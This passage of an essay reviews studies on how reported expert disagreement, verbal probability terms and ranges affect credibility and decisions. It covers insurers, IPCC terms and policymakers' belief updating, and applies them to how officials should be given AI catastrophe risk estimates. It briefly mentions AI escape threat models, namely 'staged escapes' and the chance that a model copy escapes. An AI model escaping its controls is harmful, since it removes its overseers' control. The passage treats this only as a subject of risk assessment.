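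In this review, a negative effect means that people believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. But readers should believe a claim less if experts dispute it. Gustafson and Rice themselves point out that disagreement is the only one of the four kinds of uncertainty that gives readers direct evidence against the claim. Some of the experiments also concerned vaccine safety, where a message about scientific controversy misleads people about the evidence. Experts do disagree about AI catastrophes, so reporting this can make readers less sure without misleading them.

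Reporting disagreement also appears to reduce credibility only slightly on average. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that reporting disagreement lowered credibility by 0.12 standard deviations, while admitting a lack of knowledge raised it by 0.09. Comparisons across this research are rough because researchers don't agree on how to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures in 58 studies.

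An average can also hide opposite reactions. In one experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. More agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion. So a report that smooths over disagreement, as critics said the UN panel's did, may put off readers who distrust scientists.

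Gustafson and Rice left out experiments that measured whether readers understood a message correctly. Understanding the message matters more to the official's decision than finding it persuasive. She could trust an assessor completely and still not realise that she can infer nothing from what model A leaves out.

### Vague agreement and precise conflict

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared, in three studies, how people react when two advisers give the same vague estimate and when they give conflicting precise ones. For example, both advisers might put the chance of a loss between 25% and 75%, or one might say 25% and the other 75%. People generally preferred the vague agreement and found conflicting sources less credible, even though the messages were equally informative. But when the outcome was bad, their preferences split almost evenly. This weakens the case that officials will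 be averse to conflicting estimates of a catastrophe.

People's dislike of conflicting information may also depend on having something to compare it with. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, when people chose between a small certain gain and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from vagueness or conflict. When they chose between a vague and a conflicting version of the same gamble, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. An official usually reads only one report on a subject, so she has no vaguer version to compare it with.

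People can see conflict even between compatible estimates. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson found this among 395 adults who judged pairs of ranges with the same midpoint, one inside the other. An example would be 4–6% and 2–8%. An assessor who reports a range for each model should therefore say whether the models actually contradict each other.

Insurers are closer to the official's position, since they make decisions about rare disasters for a living. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, to set yearly premiums for houses. A fire, flood or hurricane would lead to a claim of $100,000. Two modelling firms gave estimates of the yearly probability, and each participant judged three cases. The table shows the average premiums. (They are geometric means, which limit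 the influence of a few very high answers.)

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both firms say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

American insurers charged 25% more when the firms gave the same range than when they agreed on a probability of 1%, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007) had also found that 78 French actuaries charged more when the probability was uncertain. But the American insurers charged only 4.5% more when the firms disagreed than when they gave the same range, and that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The difference was significant only for fire, where insurers charged less when the firms disagreed.

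Much of the 25% could come from averaging the two estimates. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so insurers who average them will charge a quarter more than for 1%, even if they don't mind uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but in the accepted manuscript they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correction, the arithmetic mean of the premiums was still about $200 further above the expected loss than when both firms estimated 1%, so the insurers probably added something for the uncertainty itself.

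The insurers responded to disagreement by treating the risk as somewhat higher, which is mild evidence that disagreement doesn't stop people from acting. But they had to name a premium, so the experiment can't show how often people would delay if they could. An official can ask for another report instead of deciding, and Gustafson and Rice cite earlier research in which uncertainty gave people a justification for carrying on as before.

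The effect of disagreement on insurers' opinion of the firms depended on the hazard. For fire, all the insurers rated both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, 66% did when the firms agreed and 69% when they disagreed. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect modellers to agree about them. With hurricanes, about half thought it was unusual for two firms to give exactly the same 1%. AI catastrophes are more like hurricanes in this respect, so officials who know the field may not think less of modellers who disagree, though officials who expect a single scientific answer might.

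Some readers penalise conflict, so an assessor may want to present a disagreement as a range. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* explains that "between 0.1 and 0.9" could mean either that every expert is unsure or that some experts say 0.1 and others 0.9. In the second case, an official could ask the two groups what they disagree about and whether a study could settle it, but the range doesn't show that there are two groups.

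### What readers take words and ranges to mean

Words describe probabilities even less reliably. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). They took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham Now, a university news site, most people understood "very likely", which the IPCC uses for more than 90%, as about 70%.

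Printing the numbers beside the words helped, doubling the share of people whose interpretation of the most extreme terms matched the IPCC's. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave matching percentages even when they could see the numbers. Budescu told them that some participants may have let their own opinion of the event affect their answers.

If officials read low probabilities the same way, "exceptionally unlikely" will sound more likely to them than the assessor meant. A severe outcome could add to this effect. *Lost in Translation?* cites findings that people read a higher probability into a phrase when it describes a severe outcome rather than a more neutral one. An assessor who uses such phrases instead of numbers to avoid alarming people may therefore alarm them more.

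Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors give a narrower range beside a probability term when the data allow it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". AI assessors need this option even more, because the IPCC's "very unlikely" covers 0–10% and so doesn't show whether a risk is above or below the official's 2% threshold.

Ranges are also open to interpretation. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that people differed substantially in how they imagined the values to be spread within a range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motives and worldviews influenced what they imagined, even after allowing for skill with numbers and general reasoning ability. Officials who are strong in both could therefore be influenced too.

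Suppose three officials read only that the catastrophe has a probability "between 0.1% and 20%". They can interpret this range differently without contradicting the report. One treats every value as equally likely, which gives an average of about 10%. Another treats every doubling as equally likely, so she thinks the true value is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 10% and 20%. Her average is 3.8%. The third dislikes regulation and is fairly sure that the low end is right, so she gives 0.1% a weight of 95% and 20% a weight of 5%. Her average is 1.1%, and she is the only one who rejects the safeguard.

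Worldview had less influence when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. An assessor can do something similar by printing the four estimates with the evidence for each. The third official would then at least have to explain why she gives B nearly all the weight.

Van der Bles and colleagues found no comparable effect with migration statistics. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but seeing a range did not affect their trust differently from other people's. The two results are compatible because this one concerns trust in a figure, while the other concerns which values people imagine behind it. An official could therefore trust a report and still interpret its range in the way that suits her.

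### How officials use evidence

Officials seem to want research findings. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors and other municipal officials would personally pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they learned them.

Decision-makers are less good at allowing for how uncertain the findings are. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to how much a programme such as school meals would raise enrolment. They then saw invented results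 from two studies and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the results and the width of the confidence intervals, which indicate how precise a result is.

Probability theory says how far a person should move. If her old estimate has variance v₀ (a measure of how unsure she is) and the new result has variance v₁, she should move towards the new result by a fraction k of the distance:

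k = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 3 percentage points and a study finds 5. If her estimate and the study's both have a variance of 1, k is one half and she should revise her estimate to 4. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 4, k is one fifth and she should revise it only to 3.4.

The participants reacted too little to such differences in precision. They also ended up too confident. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% narrower than their starting beliefs and the new evidence justified. They changed their beliefs more after results that were better than expected than after results that were worse. The three groups did not differ significantly in these biases, although with only about 84 policymakers the study could have missed a modest difference.

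This is the strongest support for the critics' fears, because these people were close to real decisions and still favoured welcome results. Which AI estimate would be welcome isn't obvious, since a minister who has promised growth might prefer model B, while an agency that wants a larger budget might prefer model E. Decision-makers who are insensitive to precision would also give too much weight to careless models, such as the weekend model F.

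Participants took more account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies. Officials may therefore respond more readily to a simple fact about the evidence than to a technical sign of its quality. A catastrophe model has no sample size, but an assessor could write beside each estimate what the model's builders tested, such as "40 staged escapes, survival after escape not tested".

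None of the experiments described here used an AI risk assessment, and none gave officials conflicting probabilities of a catastrophe. The insurers read conflicting estimates but weren't setting policy, while Vivalt and Coville's participants read about school programmes and saw no expert disagreement about them. Researchers would need to combine the two designs to find out how reported disagreement affects officials' decisions about AI.

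### A test with officials

The organisers could show officials the same AI assessment in the five formats that supporters of the rival positions recommend. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so the organisers would need an invented case with a right answer. The £2 billion safeguard case has a right answer if officials are told to minimise expected costs.

The first two versions come from the earlier comparison of two equally trusted models whose estimates average 6.5%. In the first, both models estimate 6.5%; in the second, one estimates 0.5% and the other 12.5%. In both versions, the official can pay £100 million for a study that will show which model is right before she has to decide. She should buy the safeguard at once in the first version and pay for the study in the second, where the study is worth up to £750 million. A third version would keep the conflicting estimates,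 but the study would finish after the deadline, so waiting for it would be a mistake.

| Position | What the officials would read |
|---|---|
| Report only outcomes backed by evidence | The measured chance that a copy escapes, with no figure for the catastrophe |
| Report severe outcomes | The steps that lead to the catastrophe, and the highest estimate |
| Combine the models | A probability of 6.5% |
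| Report the disagreement | Both estimates, why they differ, and the assessor's own figure of 6.5% |
| Test decisions against every scenario | The cost of each choice if each model is right |

If officials who read both estimates pay for the study in the second version but not in the first or third, they have learned from the disagreement. If they also wait for the study in the third version, and more often than officials who read only the pooled figure, the critics are right that reporting disagreement leads to inaction.

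The organisers would test for distrust by asking for separate ratings of the estimate and the assessor. To test whether officials choose whichever expert is convenient, they would first ask officials for their views on AI regulation, then tell half that the low estimate has better evidence and the other half that the high one does. Officials who use the evidence will tend to follow it whatever they thought before, while those looking for a convenient expert will stay with their earlier opinions.

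Finding enough officials would be difficult. Suppose one format raises the share who choose correctly from 50% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the organisers would need about 170 people per format, or 850 for all five. Vivalt and Coville reached about 84 policymakers after recruiting at eight workshops, at the headquarters of two banks and by email. Each official could judge several cases, as the insurers did, which would reduce the number needed. The cases should cover different risks, because an official who saw the same case in two formats might react to the contrast between the formats.

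The organisers should also ask each official to write a short briefing for her minister, who probably won't read the assessment. They could then count how many briefings mention that the models disagree, and how many explain why.
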